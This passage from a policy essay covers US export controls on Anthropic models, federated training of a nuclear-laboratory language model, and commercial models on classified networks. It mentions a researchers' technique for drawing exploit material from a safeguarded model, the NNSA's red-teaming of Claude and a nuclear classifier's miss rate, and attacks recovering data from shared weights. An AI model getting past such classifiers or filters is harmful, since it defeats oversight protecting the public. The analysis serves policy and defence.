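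Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. The letter lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said the organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

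On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that neither model needed a licence any longer, including for deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day. It had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

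### Is using a model an export?

The order arose from worry about the models' skill at hacking and had nothing to do with sensitive training data. But if letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it, the Colorado company would have to consider whether it needs a licence for every foreign customer who logs in, whatever the model answers.

BIS had previously taken the opposite view, holding in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown adds that Congress has been considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The Harvard Law Review essay also compares using Fable with receiving object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States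 as a deemed export, even though people can sometimes, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. A user of Fable receives even less, because the weights never leave the company's servers.

The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, having access to the model is similar to copying it slowly and imperfectly. This supports limiting bulk use by competitors, but it does not justify requiring a Canadian legal assistant to get a licence to ask one question.

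A narrower theory is that an individual answer is an export when it contains controlled technology. This theory, which the institute holds, fits the existing definitions much better. But it would not have supported the June order, because Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave a court little to decide. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had also asked what standard Commerce applied and whether it had followed the review process in the Export Control Reform Act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of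 BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). On that view, Commerce could issue a similar order at any time, and foreign businesses that rely on American models have to plan for that possibility.

### Broad controls or a few strict ones

The main objection to applying these rules fully is that it would make American models much less useful for little benefit. The two regimes cover much of aerospace, defence, advanced manufacturing and computing. A model that refused every question that might involve a controlled item would be nearly useless to engineers and students, most of whom ask for ordinary reasons. Even Anthropic's filter for a single technique increased the number of harmless requests blocked during routine coding. Foreigners could also turn to Chinese models from companies such as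 DeepSeek and Moonshot, which do not face comparable restrictions.

The June order offers some evidence for this. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify them. Kimi could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, and the test covered only what the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable, not everything that Mythos could do. Still, if a Chinese model gives the same answer, denying foreigners the American one achieves very little. Under the EAR, BIS may relax a control when foreign suppliers offer something comparable, but it does so item by item, which is awkward for a model that can produce information about thousands of items.

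The institute instead proposes a risk-based approach, in which the agencies would expect strict safeguards for the most dangerous technologies and allow more flexibility for the many other dual-use items. They would not require a company to prevent every controlled answer, which no filter can do, and they would consider what foreign models already offer. In line with this approach, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical features that concern it under a temporary entry on the control list, so that every developer would know the threshold before releasing a model.

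This seems much better than enforcing the rules in full or ignoring them, but it depends on the agencies saying which technologies matter most. The institute wrote that neither agency had issued authoritative guidance on models' answers. Until they issue guidance, strict liability formally applies to trivial and serious cases alike, and a company has to guess which ones the government cares about. A public list would also show adversaries where to look, so some of the guidance might have to be confidential.

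The objection about foreign competition is also much weaker for a model trained on controlled data than for a general one. DeepSeek can train on the same textbooks as an American company, but it does not have the Colorado company's measurements. Nobody abroad offers a substitute, so restricting the model protects something. Such a model is also easier to restrict, because the company knows what the data is and can decide who gets an account before it trains anything. There is a good case for regulating such models at the strict end of a risk-based scheme, even if the government leaves general models mostly alone.

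## A language model trained inside three US nuclear weapons laboratories

Controlling a model is simplest when the data's owners also train the model and are its only users. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have built a language model along these lines, called Chandler. Sandia leads the project, and the NNSA pays for it through its Advanced Simulation and Computing programme. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own files and shares only the weights with the others.

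### Why the laboratories wanted their own model

The project is meant to help with nuclear deterrence work. Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* says that modernisation in this field takes over a decade and that the laboratories hope AI will shorten it significantly. Rajamanickam finds that commercial models answer the laboratories' specialised questions poorly. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA programme, told Sandia Lab News that the agency needs a lasting ability to "train, and consistently retrain" models on its classified datasets. The models would need retraining because the laboratories keep producing results and better base models keep appearing.

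The three laboratories belong to the same agency but cannot simply combine their files. The abstract of a talk by the Sandia team, published by NVIDIA (2025), mentions restrictions on sharing documents between the laboratories but does not explain them. The main one is presumably need-to-know, under which people with a security clearance may read only the secret documents at their level that their work requires. A combined archive would also let a spy steal all three laboratories' files from one place.

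Commercial models that run on classified networks are an alternative to Chandler. Los Alamos has run OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer, which is on such a network, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*. A strong commercial model that could search one laboratory's files might well answer questions about them better than a retrained Llama 3, but it could not use the other two laboratories' files without permission to read them. The case for Chandler therefore depends largely on how often questions need knowledge from more than one laboratory, and nobody has published that figure.

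### How the training works

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Each laboratory starts with an identical copy of a base model. The team has used Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, and later added Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion.
2. Each laboratory continues the pretraining on its own documents and its own computers. The three copies become slightly different.
3. Each laboratory sends its weights to a central server at Sandia, over an encrypted connection that the laboratory itself opens.
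4. The server averages the three sets of weights.
5. The server sends the averaged weights back, and the next round starts from them.

Suppose that one of the billions of weights starts a round at 0.20, and that training changes it to 0.26 at Sandia and 0.23 at Livermore but leaves it at 0.20 at Los Alamos. The average is 0.23, and all three copies begin the next round with that value. The standard version of the method, called federated averaging, gives more influence to sites with more data:

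*w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + *n*₃*w*₃) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃)

Here *w*₁ is the first site's value for the weight and *n*₁ is the amount of data that site trained on. Carlson notes that the laboratories' datasets differ in size, so the choice of formula matters for Chandler. The laboratory with the largest archive will dominate the model if the server counts every token equally, while a small archive will have more influence than its share of the data if the server counts every laboratory equally.

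Averaging works only while the copies remain fairly similar. If a copy trains alone for too long, it becomes specialized in its own site's material, and averaging several such copies can produce a model that performs poorly on everything. The sites therefore have to exchange weights often, which requires transferring a lot of data when the model is large. Each copy of the largest Llama model is 130 gigabytes, so three uploads and three downloads come to 780 gigabytes a round, or about 6 terabytes over eight rounds, before any compression.

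In the team's earlier version, called swarm learning, the server only coordinated the work, and a randomly chosen laboratory did the averaging in each round. But averaging requires holding several copies of the model in memory, and the laboratories did it on shared machines that other staff use to log in. For the larger models, the team moved the averaging to the server. It also worked with the makers of the training software to reduce the memory needed, and Carlson says this is no longer a bottleneck.

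### The test on public papers

Before using their own documents, the laboratories practised on 2 billion tokens of recent papers from the public repository arXiv, divided equally among the sites. Because the papers are public, the team could also train a model on all of them in one place, which it cannot do with the laboratories' restricted files.

| Model size | All the papers, one site | One third of the papers, Sandia only | All the papers, federated |
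|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion weights | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion weights | 38 hours | 12 hours | Unfinished |

Carlson's figures are for two passes through the text. The largest model took less time than the middle one because the team used 64 processors for it instead of four.

Federated training was faster than training at one site because three machines shared the work. If splitting the work added no time, the federated runs would have taken about as long as the Sandia-only runs, which covered a third of the text. They took 4 hours longer for the smallest model and 13 hours longer for the middle one. Some of that time probably went on moving weights and waiting for the slowest machine, and Carlson says it can also include time in a queue. Two of the three machines Carlson lists for these runs, Hops and El Dorado,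 belong to Sandia, so the delays between three separate laboratories could be longer.

These figures measure speed, and Carlson gives no scores comparing the quality of the federated model with that of the one trained in one place. Carlson reports that the models improved when the team added reinforcement learning, in which another language model judges the answers, but this made training much more expensive.

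Splitting similar papers equally among the three sites also made the test easier. Each site's copy of the model would have learned much the same things from its third, so the copies were unlikely to diverge much. The laboratories' real archives (Sandia's first batch was about 150 million tokens) are presumably much less alike.

### A harder test with chemistry

*Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate experiment, the chemistry run on four Energy Department supercomputers mentioned earlier, in which each site received different data. The experiment used a public set of 3.3 million chemistry questions and answers, and none of the machines belonged to the weapons laboratories.

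Perlmutter, at Berkeley, had examples of converting between different ways of writing a molecule's name, and Frontier, at Oak Ridge, had descriptions of molecules. At Argonne, Aurora had chemical reactions and Polaris had properties such as solubility. The number of examples ranged from 78,000 on Polaris to 1.9 million on Aurora. The team used more than 1,700 processors in all and adjusted the work so that every machine would finish a training round in about 40 minutes.

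After each round, the team tested the shared model and the four local copies on all 14 kinds of task. The shared model's loss fell from 1.39 to 0.37 over the eight rounds and was always lower than any local copy's. Polaris's copy, which trained on the fewest examples, did worst. Perlmutter's copy did best of the four even though it had trained only on names, perhaps because every other task also requires the model to read a molecule's written form.

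This is good evidence that averaging can preserve knowledge from very different sites. But the comparison with the local copies does not show how well a model trained only at Polaris would have done. In federated averaging, every copy restarts from the shared model at the beginning of each round, so Polaris's copy was the shared model after 40 minutes of training on one site's data. The team also did not compare the result with a model trained on all the data in one place, and it stopped training before the model had fully converged, because the aim was to show that the system worked.

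In a more useful comparison, five drug companies, including AbbVie and Takeda, jointly fine-tuned a model without sharing their data. The model, OpenFold3, predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together. The jointly fine-tuned version beat the public model and every single-company model tested, according to an event abstract from NVIDIA, whose software the companies used. The abstract gives no figures, and NVIDIA and the firm that ran the project both have a commercial interest in the result.

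The chemistry team also had serious difficulty getting time on the computers. On Polaris, jobs as large as theirs typically waited more than 100 hours in the queue. The team had to reserve all four machines for the same period, which took a lot of advance negotiation with their operators, and Li and colleagues say this "does not scale". Without reservations, one site waiting in a queue can delay all the others. Kotevska and colleagues describe a newer method that accounts for expected queue times. In simulations, it reached a target accuracy 60% faster than the older methods. An agency that wants to retrain its models regularly will need a method like this or dedicated computers.

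### The move to classified machines

The laboratories have since moved Chandler's training system to classified machines and trained models on their proprietary data. Kotevska and colleagues, who reported this in September 2026, call the system "production-ready". The classified machines include Livermore's El Capitan, which in June was the second-fastest supercomputer in the world.

The word "proprietary" leaves unclear how much of the data is classified and whether any is Restricted Data. Hammond's remarks make clear that the goal is to train on classified data, and there would be little reason to use a classified supercomputer otherwise. If the data is classified, the weights have to stay in an enclave under the rules discussed earlier, and only people with suitable clearances could query the model. The laboratories have not announced which of their staff can use it.

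They also have not published any measured gain on classified tasks, so outsiders cannot tell whether training on the laboratories' data made the model better at weapons work than the original Llama, or better than a commercial model with a search tool. Kotevska and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the NNSA's facilities can reproduce the classified runs.

Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the test questions but a weaker reason to withhold a score. The NNSA could report, for example, that the model answered 20% more questions correctly after training, without revealing the questions. It may have such results and have decided that even a score would reveal too much. For now, the public case for Chandler's usefulness rests on the plausible idea that a model should do better on a subject after reading about it, and on some encouraging results from public chemistry data.

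### How shared weights can leak

Federated learning keeps the documents at each laboratory, but the laboratory sends out weights trained on them. The server has both the weights it sent to a laboratory and the weights it got back, and the difference between them depends on that laboratory's files. Kotevska and colleagues cite research in which attackers reconstructed training data from shared updates, or worked out whether a particular record had been in the training set.

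Such attacks are generally easier when an update reflects only a few examples. A round of Chandler's training mixes a great many documents, so recovering a whole report would probably be much harder, though how much harder is unknown. Kotevska and colleagues list measuring leakage from shared weights, at this scale and under realistic conditions, among the unsolved problems.

Averaging gives the laboratories some protection from one another. If all three count equally, Los Alamos can subtract its own contribution from the average, but it then has only the sum of Sandia's and Livermore's weights and no direct way to separate them. The server, which is at Sandia, receives each laboratory's weights individually. A technique called secure aggregation would let the server calculate the total without access to each laboratory's weights. Kotevska and colleagues recommend it as one of several layers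 of protection, but they do not say that the weapons laboratories use it.

The finished model is probably a bigger concern than the updates, because getting information out of it may not require an attack. An engineer at Livermore could ask an ordinary question and receive an answer based on a Sandia report that the engineer is not allowed to read. The model is partly meant to share knowledge in this way, so it is hard to distinguish sharing from leaking. A search tool can check whether a user has permission to see each document, but a model's weights are not divided by document. The laboratories should therefore give access only to people they would trust with the substance of everything the model learned.

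This seems to loosen need-to-know restrictions. The tradeoff might be sensible for three laboratories with the same mission and clearance system, especially if one laboratory's old results would save another from repeating an expensive experiment. But even if the files stay in separate buildings, someone has to decide whether the laboratories can share knowledge from documents they cannot share.

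Someone could also leak the model itself, since every participant holds a copy. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL research boosts privacy, security in federated AI* describes a method called TraMark, which hides a different watermark in each participant's copy. If a copy leaks, the model's owner can query it to identify whose it was. The method identified the source almost perfectly in tests, but the demonstration that Kotevska and colleagues list used small photographs and ten participants, a very different setting from a language model with 70 billion weights. A watermark might deter an insider who fears being caught, but it does much less against a foreign intelligence service and cannot recover leaked weights.

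### The controls, and what nobody has tested

Kotevska and colleagues group the protections for a federated system under three questions: who can connect, what can move, and where the code can run. Identity checks and encryption keys control who can connect. To limit what can move, they suggest measures besides secure aggregation, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individual contributions but usually reduces accuracy. To control where the code can run, sites can use special hardware that can prove which program it is running before it receives their data.

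The paper recommends that a project team first list the attacks it fears, then justify each control against that list, rather than use every control everywhere. Before a model, its test scores or its answers leave a site, someone should check that they are safe to release. The paper gives few specifics about the weapons laboratories. It says that only weights pass between the sites, and that the surrounding controls and release reviews manage the remaining risk.

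Each laboratory must also let outsiders' software process some of its most sensitive data. If every site inspects all the code itself, the sites duplicate a lot of work and may reach different conclusions. If they all rely on one inspector, that inspector becomes a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Kotevska and colleagues prefer a system in which several reviewers sign the software they have checked, and each site decides whose signatures to accept. They add that no shared standards exist for this yet.

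The release reviews look like the weakest part of the scheme. A reviewer must decide whether a set of weights is safe to send, but there is no validated way to measure what weights of this size would reveal. Newer privacy methods may protect data better with less loss of accuracy, but Kotevska and colleagues say researchers have only demonstrated them in controlled settings so far. Until this changes, it would be prudent to assume that anyone who receives the weights could learn anything in the training documents.

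### A memorandum to govern the weights

The laboratories could exchange weights because the executives who run the simulation programme at each site agreed a memorandum of understanding, which Sandia Lab News described in December 2025. Jen Gaudioso, who directs the programme at Sandia, said it put their "data management and weight-transfer protocols" into a single document. Without a standing agreement, the laboratories might have needed separate approval for each of the dozens of transfers in an eight-round run.

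This modest measure is useful because it sets rules for the weights, separate from those for documents, before training starts. Such paperwork matters. Kotevska and colleagues write that federated projects fail most often because people and institutions do not coordinate, and that in regulated fields agreements and approvals frequently take longer than anything else.

A memorandum between programme executives can only organise sharing that the law already allows. It cannot declassify anything or override the Atomic Energy Act. The laboratories have not published its terms, so it is unclear how it handles mistakes. Suppose Los Alamos discovers after the fifth round of training that its data for that round included a report it should have withheld. Deleting the file would not remove what the model learned from it. The safest remedy would be for all three laboratories to restart from the fourth-round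 weights and destroy every later version, although the other two would then lose computing time because of Los Alamos's mistake. A good agreement would specify who can demand this and who pays for the lost computing time.

New uses raise similar problems. Carlson's team is already adapting the training system for physics models in the Genesis Mission, the wider federal programme for AI in science. The three weapons laboratories answer to the same agency and share a budget for this work, so they can probably resolve most disputes informally. A private company or a university has different owners and different reasons to keep a copy of the weights, so an agreement with one would need enforceable terms on storage, inspection and deletion.

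## Commercial models and classified data: testing, reading and training

The weapons laboratories built Chandler on models whose weights anyone can download, so they could retrain them without a company's help. The strongest models belong to companies that keep their weights private, and an agency needs the owner's cooperation to use one with classified data. The agency can test the model for dangerous answers, let it read classified documents, or have the company train a version on them. US agencies have done the first two, and in March 2026 the press reported a Pentagon plan for the third.

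| | Testing | Reading | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Nuclear experts question Anthropic's Claude | Weapons scientists use OpenAI's o3 | The Pentagon plans military versions of commercial models |
| What the model takes in | Test questions | Documents that users give it | Classified files in bulk |
| Effect on the weights | None | None | Lasting |
| Where the weights are | In a top secret environment for the tests | On a Los Alamos supercomputer | In accredited data centres |
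| Who may query the model | The testers (the public uses an ordinary copy) | Staff of three laboratories | Presumably military users with clearances |

### Testing: a classifier for nuclear questions

A company can't easily check whether its model reveals nuclear secrets, because most of its staff aren't allowed to know them. Anthropic turned to the NNSA, which began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in a top secret environment. The agency's experts red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to get dangerous answers out of it. Working in a secure environment let them compare its answers with what they knew without revealing any of that knowledge to the company.

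After a year of this, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic's staff were allowed to read. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. The company then created hundreds of test prompts, based on examples from the NNSA, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process.

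Classified knowledge therefore shaped the list, the examples and the marking of the test, but Claude did not train on any classified text. Using invented prompts also protected Anthropic's customers, because the NNSA did not need to read their conversations.

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If *h* is the harmful share, the accuracy is 1 − 0.052*h*, which equals 0.962 when *h* is about 0.73. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If there were 300, about 219 were harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

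Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 81 right. Even a much lower rate would matter, because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. If ten out of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were harmful, a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag nine or ten of the harmful ones, along with about 1,000 harmless ones.

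The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began running it on a portion of real conversations. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing these events. A further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red teamers, who were testing Claude with harmful prompts. This is better evidence than the original test, because the red teamers did not know the classifier was running and had not written their prompts with it in mind, but Anthropic does not report how many of those prompts the classifier missed.

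A miss rate of about 5% seems tolerable for a model that learned from public text. Anyone seeking serious help with a weapon would probably have to ask many questions, and the company needs to notice only one of them to investigate the account. The same rate would be much less tolerable for a public model trained on classified files, since a single missed answer could reveal something that had never been public.

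### Reading: o3 at Los Alamos

In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer for researchers from all three weapons laboratories. According to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 Vox article by Joshua Keating, OpenAI representatives arrived in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights of o3 in locked metal briefcases. The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network. Vox dates the move to August, but in its 28 August announcement the laboratory said only that it happened "earlier this year" (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

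Customers of an AI company normally send their data to its servers. In this case, the laboratory runs OpenAI's weights on its own computers, which have no internet connection that could carry questions or answers back to OpenAI.

When a scientist gives o3 a secret report, the report affects the answer but not the weights, as with any retrieval. The next user therefore starts with the same model. The conversation text may remain on the machine, and it would need the same protection as any other secret document.

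The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* states that commercial models had until then been able to read classified data but not learn from it. Los Alamos did not spell this out in its announcement. Vox describes the results of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests as "now training data" for AI but doesn't name a model, so it may be referring to models the laboratory builds itself. Los Alamos National Laboratory's factsheet *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) calls for sustained investment and lists using weapons-test data to build "frontier-class AI models" among the benefits, so the laboratory evidently doesn't think it is enough for models to read the data.

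According to the announcement, Venado's new tasks include studying how plutonium ages and safeguarding against biological threats. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that AI analysis of the secret data might lead to explosives that are safer to handle and weapon components that are cheaper to make. These are hopes more than results. The clearest report of actual use came from Gary Grider, the director of high-performance computing, who said, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." Heavy demand shows that scientists find the tool convenient, but not how often its answers are right or whether the classified documents improve them. Laboratory officials did not let Keating question the model.

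### The cost to open research

Venado had spent its first year on open science and preparation for classified work. Los Alamos credits it with advances in materials, disease treatment and power grid reliability. Vox reports that the move to the classified network cut off several ongoing research projects, but does not name them.

The laboratory had always planned the move, and some of the displaced work could presumably go to other machines, such as Chicoma, a Los Alamos supercomputer for open science. Two new supercomputers should eventually replace the lost capacity. Mission is for weapons research, and the laboratory says Vision will be available for unclassified work. Vox reported that both would start up in the summer of 2026. By July, however, the schedule in the laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) put their full deployment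 in 2027 and 2028. Open projects that needed a machine like Venado may therefore wait two years or more for a replacement.

People arguing for enclaves can easily overlook the computing power that other users lose. A company can serve a cancer researcher and a bank from the same data centre, but the laboratory could not keep Venado on a classified network and also leave it open to outside scientists. Every large model that an agency runs in an enclave uses scarce computers that others could have used. The agency that decides on the move has little reason to consider this loss, because it falls on people who get nothing from the secret work.

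### Training: the Pentagon's plan

The Pentagon has discussed letting companies such as OpenAI and xAI train separate military versions of their models on classified data, which could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Decoder's account of these discussions relies on an MIT Technology Review report whose source was an unnamed defence official. Earlier training contracts covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

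According to the official, an accredited data centre would hold both the classified data and a copy of the company's model. The department would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a suitable clearance. Before using any classified data, the department would test how well models perform with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

These conditions are sensible, but the reported terms leave out who would own the trained weights. The weights would combine a company's most valuable asset with government secrets. The company could not take them back to its own servers without exposing the secrets, and the department might be unable to update them without the company.

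A dispute could therefore leave both sides stuck, and the department has already had one. In early 2026 it fell out with Anthropic, reportedly over how the military was using Claude, and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued. Claude had been the only model from the department's original AI partners in use on its classified systems, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, concluded that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". A department that only lets models read its documents can switch suppliers without moving them, but one that has trained a model loses that work when it switches and has to pay for the training again.

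On 1 May 2026 the department announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft, had agreed to deploy their AI on its classified networks, up to the top secret level. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had authorisation. It reported terms for running models on these networks, but none for training on the data there. Michael said the department had also sought open-source models. These could make training easier to arrange, since the department could retrain a model with public weights itself, as the weapons laboratories did.

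The department has also added models for less sensitive work. GenAI.mil, its general AI portal, is approved for data up to controlled unclassified information, and more than 1.3 million staff used it in its first five months. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August. ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Portals and network agreements give far more people a model that can read sensitive files, and they do not depend on the training plan.

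### Leaks between cleared users

Training inside an accredited data centre should keep the data from the public, but, as with Chandler, the model's answers may reveal it to people within the government who have no need to know it. The risk is greater here because the Pentagon's most sensitive programmes keep their own lists of who may know about them.

Suppose a department trains a model on thousands of reports, including one that an analyst based on an informant inside a foreign ministry. An analyst in another office, with the same clearance level, later asks the model about that ministry. The answer includes a detail that only a few people there could have known. The informant is now in more danger, even though nobody stole anything or tried to trick the model, and both analysts may be unaware of it.

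The same thing could happen through users' questions. If the department trains the next version of a model on old conversations, a question that revealed a planned operation could influence an answer to someone who had no right to know about it.

Agencies were already worried about exposing information to the wrong people, and a small industry now helps them avoid this. Nicolas Chaillan, whose company Ask Sage supplies an AI platform to thousands of defence teams, told Fortune (2026) that the market was probably worth $2 billion. A retrieval system can apply each file's permissions, and someone can correct a wrong label before the next search. Once a model has been trained on a file, nobody can relabel the facts in its weights, and the person asking a question may not know which programme the answer came from.

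The department could train the model to refuse questions that cross these boundaries, but the model would need each user's access rights and a way to identify what it had learned from restricted files. Refusals also make a tool less useful. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", citing records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. That request makes sense for soldiers with lawful work to do, but it is hard to reconcile with using refusals to keep secrets apart.

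The safest rule for Chandler, limiting access to people who may see everything the model trained on, quickly becomes restrictive here. If a model is trained on five programmes, and half of all analysts have access to each one independently of the others, only one analyst in 32 could use it. The same people often have access to related programmes, so the fraction might be higher, but each added source would still tend to shrink the group. The department could instead keep the secrets apart by training a separate model for each programme, but this would cost more and lose the ability to connect facts from different programmes, which is a large part of the reason for training on them together.

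The department could measure the problem inexpensively with its planned tests on unclassified data. It could plant invented facts in one group's training data and then have another group ask ordinary questions on the same subjects. If the invented facts appear in the answers, real ones probably would too. Their absence would be less conclusive, because the questions might not have touched on them.

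### When reading is enough

Letting a model read documents gives most of the benefit of training on them when a few passages contain the answer, a search can find them, and the model already understands the subject. An engineer who wants to know what earlier inspections found about a corroded valve needs the inspection reports and a model that can understand them. Training the model on every report the laboratory owns would add little. The engineer can also check the answer against the reports, whereas a model answering from its training may give an inaccurate figure without a source.

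Retrieval should cover more cases as general models improve, because a model that knows more physics needs less explanation. On an isolated network, though, someone has to bring in the new weights, as OpenAI did with o3. A retrieval system can then use the new model with the same documents, while a laboratory that relies on training has to repeat the training on each new model.

Reading is awkward when the answer depends on many documents. A model that can read 200,000 tokens at a time would have to read the 150 million tokens in Sandia's first batch for Chandler in 750 parts. It could take notes on each part, but the notes would leave things out, and a question on a different subject might require starting again. Training takes a lot of work at the start, but the model can then draw on general patterns from the whole archive in every answer.

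A search tool is better than training for recovering a forgotten result from a single old report, provided the search finds the report, because a model trained on it may not retain the fact. Training is better for teaching a model what thousands of reports have in common, such as a laboratory's vocabulary and usual methods. A model that had learned this vocabulary could also improve searches by suggesting old project names or technical terms that nobody would now think to type.

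Reading also cannot replace training when the data consists mostly of measurements or simulations. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) describes a model with 3 billion weights that predicts how and when materials break. The team trained it on large sets of simulated failures, and it works across five materials, including steel, aluminium and shale. Earlier models typically had fewer than a million weights and needed retraining for each material. The new model is also faster than a conventional physics simulation. A language model could read extensively about fractures and still be unable to make such predictions, because the useful pattern is in the numerical data and nobody has described it in words.

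A language model with access to the numbers could, however, write a program that trains a small model on them. The small model would still contain sensitive information, so it would have to stay in the enclave. But it would do only one job, and the laboratory would know exactly which dataset it came from and could delete it without losing anything else. For much scientific data, this seems better than including the measurements in the training data of a general model that many people use for unrelated work.

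For text, an agency could train a model on the least sensitive documents that teach the language of the field, such as manuals and unclassified reports, and use retrieval for the most closely held files. The model would then understand the staff's questions, and permissions would still control access to those files. Before committing to train on secret files, the Pentagon could estimate whether doing so would make the answers much better. In its unclassified trials, it could give the same questions to a model trained on a set of documents and to one that can only search them.

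## The Genesis Mission: training on the US government's scientific data

Chandler and the Pentagon's plan involve data that is closed to almost everyone. The Genesis Mission, a federal programme led by the Energy Department, covers a much wider range of data, from particle physics measurements to nuclear test records, and includes universities and companies as well as cleared staff. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). According to the order, federal scientific datasets are the largest such collection in the world, and the government will use them to train "scientific foundation models".

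### What the order requires

The order's centrepiece is the American Science and Security Platform, which is supposed to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing, datasets, AI agents and robotic laboratories. It should also offer foundation models for particular sciences. The order names six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. It gave the Energy Secretary a year of deadlines, of which these matter most here:

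| Due | Task | What the department has made public |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national challenges for AI to work on | A list of 26, since extended to 33 |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more | General guidance on managing data |
| 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | A demonstration on 22 July |
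| 24 November 2026 | Send the president a first annual report | A fact sheet |

The order does not require the department to publish the choice of datasets, the plan or the annual report.

Several clauses deal with sensitive data. The platform must meet existing classification and cybersecurity rules. For outside partners, the Secretary must vet the people who use the data and models and set "uniform and stringent" rules on access, including compliance with "classification, privacy, and export-control requirements".

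These clauses mostly cover who gets access. They leave open how to decide whether a dataset is fit for training. Suppose a laboratory has forty years of corrosion tests, a few of them from a naval reactor. The laboratory, a classification officer or the team training the model could make the decision, and each would probably weigh the risk differently. The order calls for "risk-based cybersecurity measures" when the department adds datasets, but these only protect the corrosion data from theft and don't help anyone decide whether a model should be trained on it.

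The order also doesn't specify what restrictions apply to the finished model. The model could inherit the strictest restriction on anything in its training data, which is also the safest rule for Chandler. But then a handful of restricted files could keep thousands of university researchers from using it. The other option is to restrict the model only if testing shows that it reveals something it shouldn't, but nobody has validated the tests this would require. Inheriting the strictest restriction seems the better default, with an exception when the data's owner is satisfied that the restricted part makes no difference to the model.

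Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), writing for the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, raise other unanswered questions in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, such as whether the platform will be open to scientists generally or limited to national security work. They add that an executive order cannot create new funding or legal powers. The Energy Department therefore could not use this one to loosen the export rules.

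### The first year

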